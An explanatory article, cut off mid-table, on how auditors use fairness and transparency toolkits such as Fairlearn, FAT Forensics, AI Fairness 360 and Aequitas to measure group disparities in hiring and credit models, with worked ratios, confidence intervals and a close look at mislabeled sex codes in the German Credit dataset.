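# Auditing and certifying machine-learning systems with fairness and transparency toolkits

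## What do auditors and certifiers need to know, and what can a code library tell them?

An audit of a predictive system examines the system against stated criteria and reports the findings. A predictive system is a model that scores or classifies people, such as applicants for a loan or a job, together with the data, thresholds and procedures through which its scores affect decisions. Some audits are compulsory. New York City has required them for automated hiring tools since July 2023, and Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) use that law as their worked example in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. Their firm, BABL AI, carries out such audits, so they have both experience and a stake in the subject.

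Auditors can do much of the measuring with toolkits. These are software libraries, many of them free and open source, that compare outcomes between groups, test how robust predictions are, or explain predictions. Somebody then has to use the resulting numbers to reach the conclusion about the system that a certifier, regulator or court wants.

### Audit, certification, conformity assessment, assurance

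Most of the vocabulary comes from older industries. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, defines "conformity assessment" as any demonstration, by the provider or an outside body, that a product, process, service or organisation meets specified requirements. This includes testing, which means determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure and is roughly what a fairness function does. An audit goes further, because the auditor gathers information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far requirements fixed beforehand are met. Those requirements are hard to fix for machine learning. An auditor cannot check that "the tool shall be fair" until someone has specified which groups to compare, on which outcome, and how large a gap between them is acceptable.

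Certification is a third party's formal statement, following a review and a decision, that the object meets the requirements. When a provider makes the same statement about its own product, it is called a "declaration". Certifiers can themselves be accredited, which means another body attests that they are competent and impartial. ISO does not certify, and its *Conformity assessment* page refers anyone who wants a certificate to an external certification body. ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee of its own, so an employer with a certified hiring tool could still lose a discrimination case.

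"Assurance" is the loosest of these words, but it generally means justified confidence that a claim about a system holds. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from auditing by subject. An audit covers a system's outcomes, while assurance also covers the processes that produce them and includes the audit as one major element. Lam and colleagues don't make this distinction. Their "assurance audit" of a hiring tool checks the numbers, but also whether a named party in the company is accountable for bias risks and whether the company has assessed those risks. Where to put the boundary is partly a matter of taste, but the concern about processes is real. A good result on last year's applicants is weak evidence about a vendor's current model if the vendor retrains it every month and nobody is in charge of checking it.

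### Who audits, and who relies on the result

A company's own staff carry out internal audits, mainly for its managers and developers to read. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), companies use these audits to control quality before deployment, improve the product, check compliance, and limit damage to their reputation. Internal auditors usually get the best access to data and code, but outsiders tend not to regard their findings as independent.

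External audits are for regulators, customers, the people the system scores, and the wider public. The term covers work done with or without formal access to the system. Journalists and researchers often examine a system without its owner's help, and their findings can embarrass a company into changing it. An auditor with formal access can examine records that journalists never see and give an opinion on compliance. Lam and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for work with access. A customer can also audit a supplier, as when an employer checks a vendor's screening tool before buying it. ISO/IEC calls this second-party assessment, because the customer has an interest in using the product.

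Commissioned audits, in which a company pays an outside auditor to examine its own system, are harder to classify. ISO/IEC treats such an audit as first-party if the auditor acts on the company's behalf and under its control. Lam and colleagues would allow the audited company to pay the auditor, as in financial auditing, provided that there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. The safeguards they list include banning auditors from selling other services to the same client, making them legally liable for false assurance, and having the government select them. Since payment alone reveals little about an audit's independence, a reader who wants to rely on a commissioned audit needs to know who set its scope and who could have stopped its publication.

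Even specialists classify internal auditors differently. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) counts them as independent if they work apart from the product team. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the same people are first-party assessors and cannot issue certificates.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose an auditor examines a tool that screens résumés. The audit has seven steps. The auditor can use a toolkit for one of them, measurement, and for smaller parts of three others.

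| Step | What the auditor settles or does | What a toolkit supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which tool, which version, which employers and jobs | Nothing |
| Criteria | Which law or standard applies, which groups and outcomes count, what gap is acceptable | A menu of measures, but no choice among them |
| Access | Obtains applicants' records, the tool's scores and group labels | Nothing |
| Measurement | Computes selection rates and error rates for each group | The functions |
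| Judgement | Decides whether the evidence is sound and whether the tool meets the criteria | Nothing |
| Report | Sets out findings, method, limits and an opinion | Figures and charts |
| Follow-up | Checks repairs, re-tests, suspends or withdraws a certificate | The same functions, if someone runs them again |

The criteria for an audit come from outside the software. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira et al., 2025) sorts the possible criteria into technical specifications, legal requirements and voluntary ethical principles. These categories overlap in practice, because an auditor typically needs technical measurements as evidence to establish legal compliance. The auditor still has to decide whether the measurements show that the system complies with the law.

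Existing tools cluster in the same way as the table's last column. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools up to September 2023 and interviewed 35 practitioners. They divided tool-supported auditing into seven stages, from discovering harms to advocacy and communicating results. The best-known fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, both fall into a single stage, performance analysis, along with more than a hundred other tools. They found two tools for communicating an audit's results to a broader audience. The search was mostly in English and is now three years old, so the exact counts will have changed, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to sampling.

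It also matters who runs the functions. Lam and colleagues recommend that the audited company do its own bias testing and submit the results as documents. The auditor reviews them, asks for more where needed, and then verifies them, for instance by watching the company's staff repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues argue, reasonably, that auditors who run the tests themselves are not independent enough to judge their own work, though they concede that testing by the auditor may guard better against rubber-stamping. Because the company makes the first choice of dataset, groups and outcome, the auditor has to examine those choices as closely as the calculations.

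An auditor can reasonably set aside a correct measurement if it misses the source of harm. Lam and colleagues describe a hiring tool that shows candidates to recruiters page by page, and candidates on the first page are far more likely to hear back. A ratio computed from the model's classifications could look acceptable even if the page order caused harm. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, treat this as a general weakness. Safety-critical industries such as aerospace expect an independent auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. They cite a count in which over 57% of "responsible AI" measures target the model and only 3% target the full system.

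### What a function call returns

An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that programmers can call from their own code. A low-level API offers these functions individually, and each returns plain numbers or data.

Fairlearn, which grew out of a Microsoft Research project, has typical code for comparing a model's results across groups. The programmer passes in three columns of equal length. For a tool that screens résumés, these would be the true outcome (whether the candidate was qualified), the prediction (whether the tool recommended them) and a group label such as sex. The programmer also chooses a measure. The code splits the rows by group, calculates the measure for each group, and returns one rate per group. If the measure is the false negative rate, the code returns the share of qualified women whom the tool screened out and the same share for men.

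Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* runs such a call on 18 invented records in three groups. The share of positive predictions is 0.75 for group a and 0.50 for groups b and c. The guide's first two steps, before any computing, are to identify the types of harm and then the groups that might suffer them. The code accepts any column of the right shape, so, as the guide warns, someone must first establish whether the "qualified" column measures qualification.

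A dashboard displays calculations like these on a screen. Fairlearn used to include one, a panel inside a programming notebook for comparing groups and models, but it has since moved to a separate Microsoft toolbox, according to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*. Dashboards suit exploration, but a script of function calls has an advantage for audits because another person can read and rerun it, whereas someone clicking through charts may leave no record of what they selected.

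Lam and colleagues want a finished audit report to state at least whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome, and the auditor's formal opinion. They also want it to describe what was in and out of scope, the auditor's independence, the level of assurance, and the work done. A code library can supply some of the figures, but the opinion has to come from someone who is accountable for it.

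### The basic measures

Let the tool consider 100 men and 100 women, and recommend 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The **selection rate** is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, here 0.50 for men and 0.40 for women. Two common summaries follow from it:

- **Impact ratio**: a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For women it is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.
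- **Demographic parity difference**: the highest selection rate minus the lowest, which is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10.

The two measures can lead to different conclusions. If the tool had recommended 15 men and 5 women, the difference would still be 0.10, but the impact ratio would fall to 0.33.

The **four-fifths rule** sets a threshold for the ratio. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate disadvantage to one group. In the example, the ratio for women is exactly 0.8. If the tool recommended one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78, which is below the threshold.

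Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* criticizes how developers use the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from US federal employment law, where a breach helps to open a case but does not prove illegal discrimination, and a ratio above 0.8 proves neither fairness nor legality. The rule may not last even in employment law. It was still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) in June 2026. But according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, is close to rescinding its decades-old hiring guidelines, and the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

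Selection rates don't measure whether the people selected were qualified. If a company selected the same share of men and women, but chose the men carefully and the women at random, its selection rates would show no gap. Other measures therefore use the true outcomes. **Equal opportunity** compares true positive rates, the share of qualified people in each group whom the tool recommends. **Equalized odds** also compares false positive rates, the share of unqualified people in each group whom it recommends. Fairlearn's function for equalized odds returns the larger of the two gaps.

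On Fairlearn's 18 records, that function returns 1.0, the worst possible score, because of just three people. Group a contains two people with a negative true outcome, and the model got both wrong. Group b contains one, and the model got that one right. The Fairlearn function that computes rates per group can add confidence intervals, which would show how little data there is, but the programmer has to request them.

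Toolkits also produce explanations. A **surrogate explanation** is a simple model that people can read, such as a short decision tree, fitted to imitate a complex one. A **counterfactual explanation** gives changes to the inputs that would have changed a prediction. For example, a model would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $3,000 more.

### From a number to a certificate

Some toolkit builders planned for certification from the start. *FAT Forensics* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach, 2019) offered auditors "a low-level API that can be used for FAT reporting and certification", where FAT stands for fairness, accountability and transparency. But a certificate is about a particular system in use, while a function's output describes only the columns passed to it. For the résumé tool, the function returns 0.80 whether the 200 applicants came from last month's real vacancies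 or from a file the vendor put together for the test. Good behaviour under test also does not guarantee good behaviour in use. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software behaved one way during inspection and another on the road.

For a number returned by a research library to support a certificate, an independent and competent person would at least have to be able to trace it to the deployed system and recompute it.

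## How is a toolkit built so that an audit can call it?

FAT Forensics is a useful library to study because its developers wanted the same code to serve researchers and auditors. A group at the University of Bristol wrote it in Python, with funding from the defence and technology company Thales, and released it in 2019. The current version, 0.1.2, dates from the second half of 2022, and Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source packages, found no new code in the year to August 2026. But the design is simple and well documented, and the developers of better-known toolkits had to make the same choices.

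Sokol and colleagues were reacting against "paperware", code that researchers write to get a paper published and then abandon. Paperware often comes bundled with its own dataset, model and charts, so it is hard to run on anyone else's system. They were also unhappy with how companies reported on their models. Documents that developers fill in by hand take a long time and may misdescribe the system, deliberately or not. Certification needs outside bodies, and in 2019 they thought it "seems impossible" to provide these for every system that affects people. In a 2022 revision they softened this to "difficult". They proposed software that would generate parts of the reports "automatically and objectively". The arithmetic can be automatic and objective, but whoever runs the software still chooses the data, the groups and the measure.

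### Any table and any model

Sokol and colleagues designed the library's input requirements so that projects could adopt it without converting their data or models. The data must be a two-dimensional array, which is a table with a row for each person and a column for each feature. Columns can hold text or numbers. The model can be any Python object with a "fit" method, which trains it, and a "predict" method, which takes rows and returns a predicted class for each. A method for returning probabilities is optional. Models from scikit-learn, the most popular Python library for machine learning, already have this form. For any other model, a programmer writes a short wrapper.

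With the wrapper, an auditor could test a vendor's résumé model without holding a copy of it. The model can sit on a remote server, and the wrapper's "predict" method sends rows to the server and returns the answers. The auditor could also write "predict" to include the employer's cut-off score and any rule that overrides the model, and so measure more of the system than the model alone. But the wrapper doesn't prove what produces the answers. If the vendor updates the model between Monday's calls and Tuesday's, the code still runs without an error, and the auditor's results mix two versions.

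Sokol and colleagues also kept computation apart from plotting. The library requires two numerical packages, and a charting package only if someone wants charts. It can therefore be used in two ways. In "research mode", it turns data into plots, typically in an interactive notebook where someone explores a model. In "deployment mode", it returns data, so another program can put the numbers in a report or raise an alarm. They compare this with continuous integration, the practice of running automatic tests whenever programmers change their code. Similarly, a company that retrains its model every month could rerun its fairness measures each time.

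All the worked analyses in their 2019 and 2022 papers are in research mode. For deployment mode, they built an interactive dashboard on top of the library. They mention certification as a possible use but don't work through a case.

The functions cover three kinds of object (data, models and individual predictions) under three headings:

| | Fairness | Accountability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
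| Data | Similar people with different labels; size of each group | Sampling bias; how densely the data covers a region | Summary statistics |
| Models | Group fairness measures | Performance for each group | Surrogates for the whole model; effect of one feature on average predictions |
| Predictions | Counterfactuals that change a protected feature | Confidence, estimated from density | Counterfactuals; surrogates for one prediction |

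Sokol and colleagues use "accountability" in an unusual sense, to mean robustness, security, safety and privacy, though none of the listed functions tests security or privacy. The accountability column doesn't help a certifier who asks, as Lam and colleagues would, whether a company has made somebody answerable for bias risks.

### One way of splitting the data, three uses

Much of the library depends on a function that splits a table into groups. In example code by Sokol, the programmer passes in a table of invented health records and the column name "gender". The function returns each group's name and row numbers. It can also split a numerical column, such as age, at chosen thresholds.

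An auditor can use those row numbers to describe the data before involving any model. Counting the rows in each group shows whether one group is much smaller than another, and counting outcomes within each group shows whether, for example, nearly all the women have an unfavourable outcome. Both are worth knowing early, because a model tends to make more errors on groups with few examples in its training data.

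The auditor can then use the same row numbers to pick out each group's true outcomes and predictions. For each group, the library builds a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each combination of true and predicted class occurs. Accuracy, the true positive rate and most other performance measures follow from these counts by division.

A fairness check must also compare the groups. The FAT Forensics documentation page *fatf.fairness.models.measures.equal_accuracy* describes a typical function. The function takes the list of confusion matrices, calculates each group's accuracy, and compares every pair of groups. It returns a square table of true and false values, with "true" for each pair whose accuracies differ by more than a tolerance. The default tolerance is 0.2, so accuracies of 0.90 and 0.71 would pass, but 0.90 and 0.69 would not.

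That default allows a gap of nearly 20 percentage points in accuracy, which is large for a hiring or credit model. It also resembles the four-fifths rule, but it applies to a difference rather than a ratio. If an auditor applied a tolerance of 0.2 to selection rates, the earlier example of a tool that recommends 15 of 100 men and 5 of 100 women would pass with a difference of 0.10, despite its impact ratio of 0.33. A reader who sees only a true/false table can't tell a gap of 0.01 from one of 0.19.

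When the three uses share code, a programmer who fixes an error in the splitting function fixes it everywhere, but a mistake in the group labels also spreads to every result. Some results that look separate are the same calculation under two headings. The "equal accuracy" check (fairness) and the accuracy comparison (accountability) always agree when they use the same tolerance, so they count as one piece of evidence in a report that lists both.

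### What the measures flagged in the census data

Sokol and colleagues demonstrated the library on the Adult dataset, an extract from US census records that fairness researchers use very often. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The data has five race categories, which make ten pairs, and different measures flagged different pairs:

| Measure | Pairs of groups flagged |
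|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | Asian-Pacific Islander and Other |
| Demographic parity | Asian-Pacific Islander and Other; White and Other |
| Equal opportunity | None |
| True negative rate | Four pairs, including Other with Asian-Pacific Islander, Black and White |

An auditor who had chosen equal opportunity as the only criterion would have reported no disparity. Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, so it ignores errors on people whose true outcome is negative. The true negative rate covers those people. It equals one minus the false positive rate, so groups that differ on one differ by the same amount on the other. At the same tolerance, this model would therefore fail equalized odds, which also compares false positive rates, for four of the ten pairs while passing equal opportunity for all ten. Sokol and colleagues recommend comparing measures side by side because some are mutually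 incompatible. This is good advice for exploring a model, but it doesn't settle which measure should decide an audit's outcome. An auditor who chooses after seeing this table could justify either verdict.

The results also depend on the tolerance and on which class counts as "positive", neither of which Sokol and colleagues report. The library's functions have a parameter for the positive class, and FAT Forensics' page on equal accuracy gives its default as the first class. If the first class in the census data is "at most $50,000", an equal opportunity check that uses this default would compare how reliably the model recognises low earners in each group. That is a legitimate comparison, but few readers would understand "equal opportunity" that way.

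Group size is another problem. The charts show roughly 20,000 low earners in the White category but only roughly 250 in Other. Other has even fewer high earners, so a few different predictions could substantially change any rate calculated for them. Other appears in every pair that the table names. The model may serve this group badly, or the group's rates may be noisy, and true/false values without counts or confidence intervals aren't enough to tell which.

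In 2019, Sokol and colleagues wrote that income classes were most unbalanced in the Black and American Indian-Eskimo categories. In 2022 they added Other to the list. The imbalance in Other was easy to miss because each category had its own chart with its own scale, which is a good reason for auditors to work from the counts.

### A density score that runs backwards

The library also estimates how much data lies near a given person's row. It measures the distance from that row to its nth nearest neighbour in a reference sample, where the user chooses n, and converts the distance to a score between 0 and 1. A high "density" score means the neighbour is far away, so the person lies in a sparse region. The name suggests the opposite, so an auditor who reported the score without explaining it would mislead most readers.

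Sokol and colleagues treat the score as a rough guide to how far to trust a prediction, since a model should do better where it has seen many similar cases. In 2019 they used the first 10,000 rows as the reference sample and found two rows that scored above 0.5, one at 0.86 and one at 0.99. The model misclassified the one at 0.99, a high earner, as a low earner. In the 2022 version they used 1,000 reference rows and looked at four people. The model was right about both people with a score of 0 and about one of the two with a score of 1. The idea is plausible, but these few rows only illustrate it. To rely on the score, an auditor would want error rates for many rows at each level of density.

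The row with 0.99 also shows how a sound calculation can measure the wrong thing. Sokol and colleagues trace its high score to a column named "fnlwgt", where its value of 1,226,583 is in the 99.99th percentile. They don't explain the column, but the abbreviation is usually read as "final weight", a survey weight that estimates how many people in the population each respondent stands for. If that is right, the row is unusual because of how the survey sampled the population, and we learn little about the person from the score. The column also shouldn't have been an input to the model.

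The same column distorts the counterfactual explanations. For this person the library found, among others, two changes that would have led the model to predict a high income:

- raising capital gains from 0 to $25,000, with a density score of 0.99;
- raising capital losses from 0 to $4,000 and lowering "fnlwgt" from 1,226,583 to 430,985, with a density score of 0.01.

Sokol and colleagues suggest using density to discard unrealistic counterfactuals, such as one that requires a person to be 200 years old. By that test the second explanation is far better than the first, which scores badly only because it leaves the unusual survey weight in place. But nobody can change their own survey weight, and losing $4,000 on investments is poor advice for someone who wants to be classified as a high earner. A system that ranked explanations by density would therefore give this person the one they can't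 use. The second explanation is more valuable to an auditor, though, because it shows that the model reacts to a column it should never have received.

### When finding nothing counts as "fair"

Sokol and colleagues then used counterfactuals to test whether the model had treated this person fairly. They restricted the library's search to counterfactuals that change at least one protected feature. The library found none, so they concluded that the decision was fair.

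That conclusion is too strong, because a search that finds nothing may have stopped too early. In TrustyAI, another library with a counterfactual function, the search runs for a set number of steps, 10,000 by default. Even an exhaustive search would miss indirect discrimination. If a company deleted the race column, no counterfactual could change race, but the model could still use postcode or first name as a substitute. The test also covers only one person, and in this case the model had misclassified that person.

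A positive result is much more informative than a negative one. If changing only a person's recorded sex turns a rejection into an acceptance, the auditor has direct proof that the model's output depends on sex, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test in seconds. An auditor can reasonably use the function to look for violations, but when it finds none, the auditor should report how long the search ran and which features it could change.

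A check on the data has the same flaw. The function looks for pairs of people who match on every unprotected feature but have different outcomes. In Sokol's example code, the program prints "The data set is fair" if there are no such pairs. Sokol calls the example naive, because it marks every column except the diagnosis as protected, which guarantees plenty of matches. Real data has too few matches, and the test gets easier to pass as a company collects more columns. With 30 detailed columns, hardly any two people match exactly, so almost any dataset would pass, including one that records decades of discrimination.

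### Building an explanation from parts

The library's explanations of single predictions are surrogates, and they show its modular design at its best. The starting point is LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction. Sokol and colleagues split the method into steps that a programmer can replace one at a time, and named the result bLIMEy, for "build LIME yourself". For a rejected job applicant, the steps would be:

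1. Translate the features into a form that people can read, for instance by putting years of experience into bands. If the columns are already readable, skip this step.
2. Generate imaginary applicants who resemble the real one.
3. Run the original model on the imaginary applicants and record its predictions.
4. Optionally, drop the less important features and give more weight to the imaginary applicants closest to the real one.
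5. Train a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to reproduce those predictions.
6. Read the explanation off the simple model. A linear model gives a weight for each feature, and a tree gives a chain of rules.

If the imaginary applicants in step 2 cover the whole range of the data, the surrogate describes the model in general. If they are all close to one applicant, the surrogate describes the model's prediction for that applicant.

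Each step is a choice that can change the explanation. Sokol and colleagues show this with two surrogates for the same prediction, on an artificial dataset shaped like two interlocking half-moons. An almost vertical line would have separated the classes well near the chosen point, but the rest of the data tilted the linear surrogate. A decision tree followed the real boundary much more closely. This is fair evidence that the type of surrogate matters, but it covers a single point in a dataset with two features, and they judged the fit by eye. An auditor can't look at the boundary of a model with 40 features and would need a numerical measure of fit, such as the share of imaginary applicants on whom the surrogate and the original model agree.

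Two auditors could therefore give different reasons for the same rejection without either making a mistake. Their reports would be comparable only if both recorded how they generated the imaginary applicants, which surrogate they fitted, and which random seed they used. The library's developers fix this seed when they run its tests, according to Sokol and colleagues, and auditors should do the same.

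Modularity also affects how errors spread between toolkits. Sokol and colleagues note that Microsoft's Interpret and Oracle's Skater both include LIME's code, so both inherit its known difficulty in explaining predictions faithfully. They preferred to write their own version from scratch. Because Interpret and Skater share this code, matching LIME explanations from the two do not independently confirm each other.

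### Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas

Three other toolkits are better known than FAT Forensics for measuring group disparities. They differ most in which groups they compare, and that choice can determine what an auditor finds. Suppose a résumé tool recommends 50 of 100 White applicants, 44 of 80 Asian applicants and 5 of 20 Black applicants. The selection rates are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.25, respectively.

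| Toolkit | What the auditor passes in | Which groups it compares | Result in the example | Built-in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAT Forensics | Data, true and predicted classes, a column to split by | Every pair | Flags Black–White and Black–Asian, at a tolerance of 0.2 | A difference of 0.2, for equal accuracy |
| Fairlearn | True outcomes, predictions, group labels, a choice of measures | The highest and the lowest | Difference 0.30, ratio 0.45 | None |
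| AI Fairness 360 | Outcomes or predictions, a protected attribute, the name of the privileged group | The privileged group and everyone else | Ratio 0.98, with White as the privileged group | None |
| Aequitas | A table of scores, outcomes and attributes, and a reference group | Each group and the reference group | Ratios 0.50 (Black) and 1.10 (Asian), with White as the reference | Ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 pass |

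IBM's AI Fairness 360 gives by far the most reassuring figure. Its function divides the selection rate of the "unprivileged" group by that of the privileged group, and here the "unprivileged" group combines Asian and Black applicants. The audited tool recommends 49 of these 100 people, so the ratio is 0.98, which hides the low rate for Black applicants. The function works as documented, and an auditor can avoid the problem by comparing two groups at a time. But the auditor has to think of doing this, and a vendor who wants a good figure has no reason to make the comparison.

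The same function can also measure the wrong thing if a programmer forgets to supply the model's predictions. According to the documentation of AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), the function accepts true outcomes, predictions or both, and uses only the predictions if it receives both. If it receives only true outcomes, it returns the ratio for those outcomes, a plausible number that describes past hiring rather than the model. Someone who reads only the report would not notice the mistake, but someone who reads the code would see it at once. Unlike the census demonstration, the function has a separate parameter for sample weights, which keeps a column like "fnlwgt" out of the model's inputs.

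Fairlearn's central tool is MetricFrame, which produced the rate for each group in the previous section's three-column example. It is more flexible than the other interfaces because the programmer can supply almost any measure that compares true outcomes with predictions. Fairlearn's *Example Notebooks* include cases with more than two classes, charts with error bars, and several protected features at once. If an auditor passes in both sex and race, MetricFrame reports on each combination, such as Black women. This can reveal a disparity that neither feature shows alone, but it also leaves fewer people in each group, which makes the estimates less reliable. Two sexes and five race categories make ten groups, and the 20 Black applicants in the example might become 12 women and 8 men. The online tutorial *Measuring Group Fairness*, which applies Fairlearn to a tool that US courts use to predict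 reoffending, therefore covers the reliability of estimates as well as the code.

Fairlearn also contains methods for changing a model to shrink its gaps. An auditor should leave these to the company, because an auditor who used them would then be judging their own work.

Aequitas is aimed at policymakers as well as programmers, according to PyCon DE's conference page *Fairness in decision-making with AI*, which may explain why it goes further than Fairlearn towards a verdict. It compares each group with a reference group that the auditor names, and by default it passes ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. In the example, it would fail the tool for Black applicants and pass it for Asian applicants. If the auditor had named Asian applicants as the reference group, the ratio would be 0.91 for White applicants and 0.45 for Black applicants. The verdict would be the same, but the reported disparity would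 be larger. The lower limit matches the four-fifths rule. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, warn computer scientists against treating that rule as the law itself.

A built-in threshold is convenient, and it at least prevents a company from choosing its limit after seeing the results. But people tend to accept defaults. On balance, Fairlearn's approach suits audits better, because an auditor who gets a value such as 0.45 with no threshold has to state a criterion and defend it.

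The auditor also has to supply the line between "recommended" and "not recommended". Many hiring tools produce a score, such as 0 to 100, but Fairlearn's function for demographic parity difference works only on classes. Fairlearn's documentation gives a stricter definition for scores: the share of people who score at least z must be the same in every group, for every cut-off z. These shares can match at one cut-off and differ widely at another. If men and women are equally likely to score above 50 but men are twice as likely to score above 80, an audit with a cut-off of 50 finds no gap. An employer who interviews only people with scores above 80 would still interview two men for every woman if equal numbers applied. The auditor therefore has to find out which cut-off each employer uses and whether it changes between vacancies.

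## How do function calls become an audit finding?

The German Credit dataset is small and public, so anyone can follow an audit of it from function call to finding. It covers 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition of the data. The 700 borrowers who repaid as agreed count as good risks, and the other 300 as bad risks. Fairness researchers usually divide the borrowers into 310 women, including 109 bad risks, and 690 men, including 191 bad risks, as in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022).

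These counts match the data file, but the labels "women" and "men" are wrong for almost 30% of the borrowers. The notes to the corrected edition explain that one code mixes men and women, and a German codebook for the same data gives the numbers. It still makes sense to start with the usual labels, because an auditor gets those from a typical library.

### One call, two ratios

Fairlearn's MetricFrame can compare the groups by difference or ratio once it has calculated their rates, as Weerts, Dudík and colleagues explain in *Fairlearn* (2023). In pseudocode, the audit is:

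```
data  = load("german_credit")
good  = (data["credit_risk"] == 1)        # 1 = good risk, 2 = bad risk
group = extract_sex(data["status_and_sex"])

frame = MetricFrame(metrics = selection_rate,
                    y_true  = good,
                    y_pred  = good,       # no model yet: outcomes stand in
                    sensitive_features = group)

frame.by_group      # women 0.648, men 0.723
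frame.ratio()       # lowest rate / highest rate = 0.897
```

Nobody has trained a model yet, so the auditor passes in the recorded outcomes twice, as both the actual outcomes and the predictions. The code runs normally, but the "selection rate" it returns is a repayment rate. The file includes only people who received loans, so it can't show whom the bank turned away. The four-fifths rule compares the rates at which groups are selected, so it is an awkward fit for this data.

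For good risks, the rates are 201/310 = 0.648 for women and 499/690 = 0.723 for men. The ratio is 0.897, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the programmer types 2 instead of 1 in the second line, the code counts bad risks, and the rates become 0.352 for women and 0.277 for men. The lower rate divided by the higher is then 0.787, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

The gap is 7.5 percentage points whether one counts good risks or bad risks, but it is proportionally larger for bad risks because their rates are lower. Counting bad risks can make sense. In the documentation for its fairness library, Oracle calls a model that labels loan applicants "high risk" punitive, because it picks out people for a negative outcome, and recommends comparing how often such a model wrongly flags people in each group. But the four-fifths rule concerns the favourable outcome, so the relevant figure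 is 0.897, and an auditor who reported 0.787 as a breach would be misapplying the rule.

Both ratios also depend on how the bank drew its sample. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the sample heavily overrepresents bad credits. If only 5% of the bank's borrowers were bad risks, scaling down the bad risks in both groups to match would raise the ratio for good risks from 0.897 to 0.98, closer to parity, and lower the ratio for bad risks from 0.787 to 0.72, further from it.

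### How much of the gap could be chance?

A different sample of borrowers would have given somewhat different rates. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how different. It comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the sizes of the two groups, $x_1$ and $x_2$ the numbers of people with the outcome, and $R$ the ratio of the two rates. A common approximation works on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

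$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{x_1}-\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{x_2}-\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

and the interval runs from $R\,e^{-1.96s}$ to $R\,e^{1.96s}$. For good risks, $s$ is 0.048, and for bad risks it is 0.099.

| Outcome counted | Women | Men | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good risk | 0.648 | 0.723 | 0.897 | 0.816 to 0.985 |
| Bad risk | 0.352 | 0.277 | 0.787 | 0.649 to 0.955 |

The whole interval for good risks lies above 0.8, so the pass is fairly secure. The interval for bad risks extends well above and below 0.8, so we can't tell from the data which side of the threshold the true ratio is on. Reporting only "pass" for one group and "fail" for the other would hide this difference in certainty.

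The pooled two-sample z-test asks whether there is a gap at all. It divides the difference between the two rates by the standard error that the difference would have if both groups shared one underlying rate $p$:

$$z=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}=\frac{0.352-0.277}{\sqrt{0.3\times0.7\times\left(\frac{1}{310}+\frac{1}{690}\right)}}\approx2.4$$

If the groups really had the same rate, about 1.7% of samples would show a gap at least this large in either direction. Counting good risks instead of bad ones changes only the sign of $z$, so at least this test doesn't depend on which outcome the programmer chose.

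Some libraries include such a test. Holistic AI lists a "2SD-Rule", which expresses the difference in standard deviations, alongside the four-fifths rule. The documentation gives the rule's fair range as −0.1 to 0.1, although the name suggests −2 to 2. SolasAI treats a disparity as practically significant only if it is statistically significant and the ratio is below a limit the user sets. With a limit of 0.8, SolasAI would clear the ratio of 0.897 and flag the ratio of 0.787, so the auditor still has to choose the outcome.

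Requiring both conditions makes sense for large groups. With 50,000 people in each group and rates near 50%, a gap of one percentage point gives a z of about 3.2, though few people would call it serious. In small groups, the same requirement allows serious gaps to pass the audit. If a tool recommends 12 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is only 0.58, but z is 1.6, below the usual cut-off of 1.96.

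### Most of the "women" are men

The data file has no column for sex. It has one column that combines sex with marital status, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the edition that most researchers download, gives five labels for it. One of these labels is "female: divorced/separated/married". The University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, a German codebook for the same data, shows that the bank used only four codes, and that code 2 covered both women who were not single and men who were. The codebook also gives each category's percentage of the good and the bad loans, which convert to whole numbers of people:

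| Code | Borrowers | Good risks | Bad risks | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divorced or separated men | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| 2 | Divorced, separated or married women | 72 | 34 | 32% |
| 2 | Single men | 129 | 75 | 37% |
| 3 | Married or widowed men | 402 | 146 | 27% |
| 4 | Single women | 67 | 25 | 27% |

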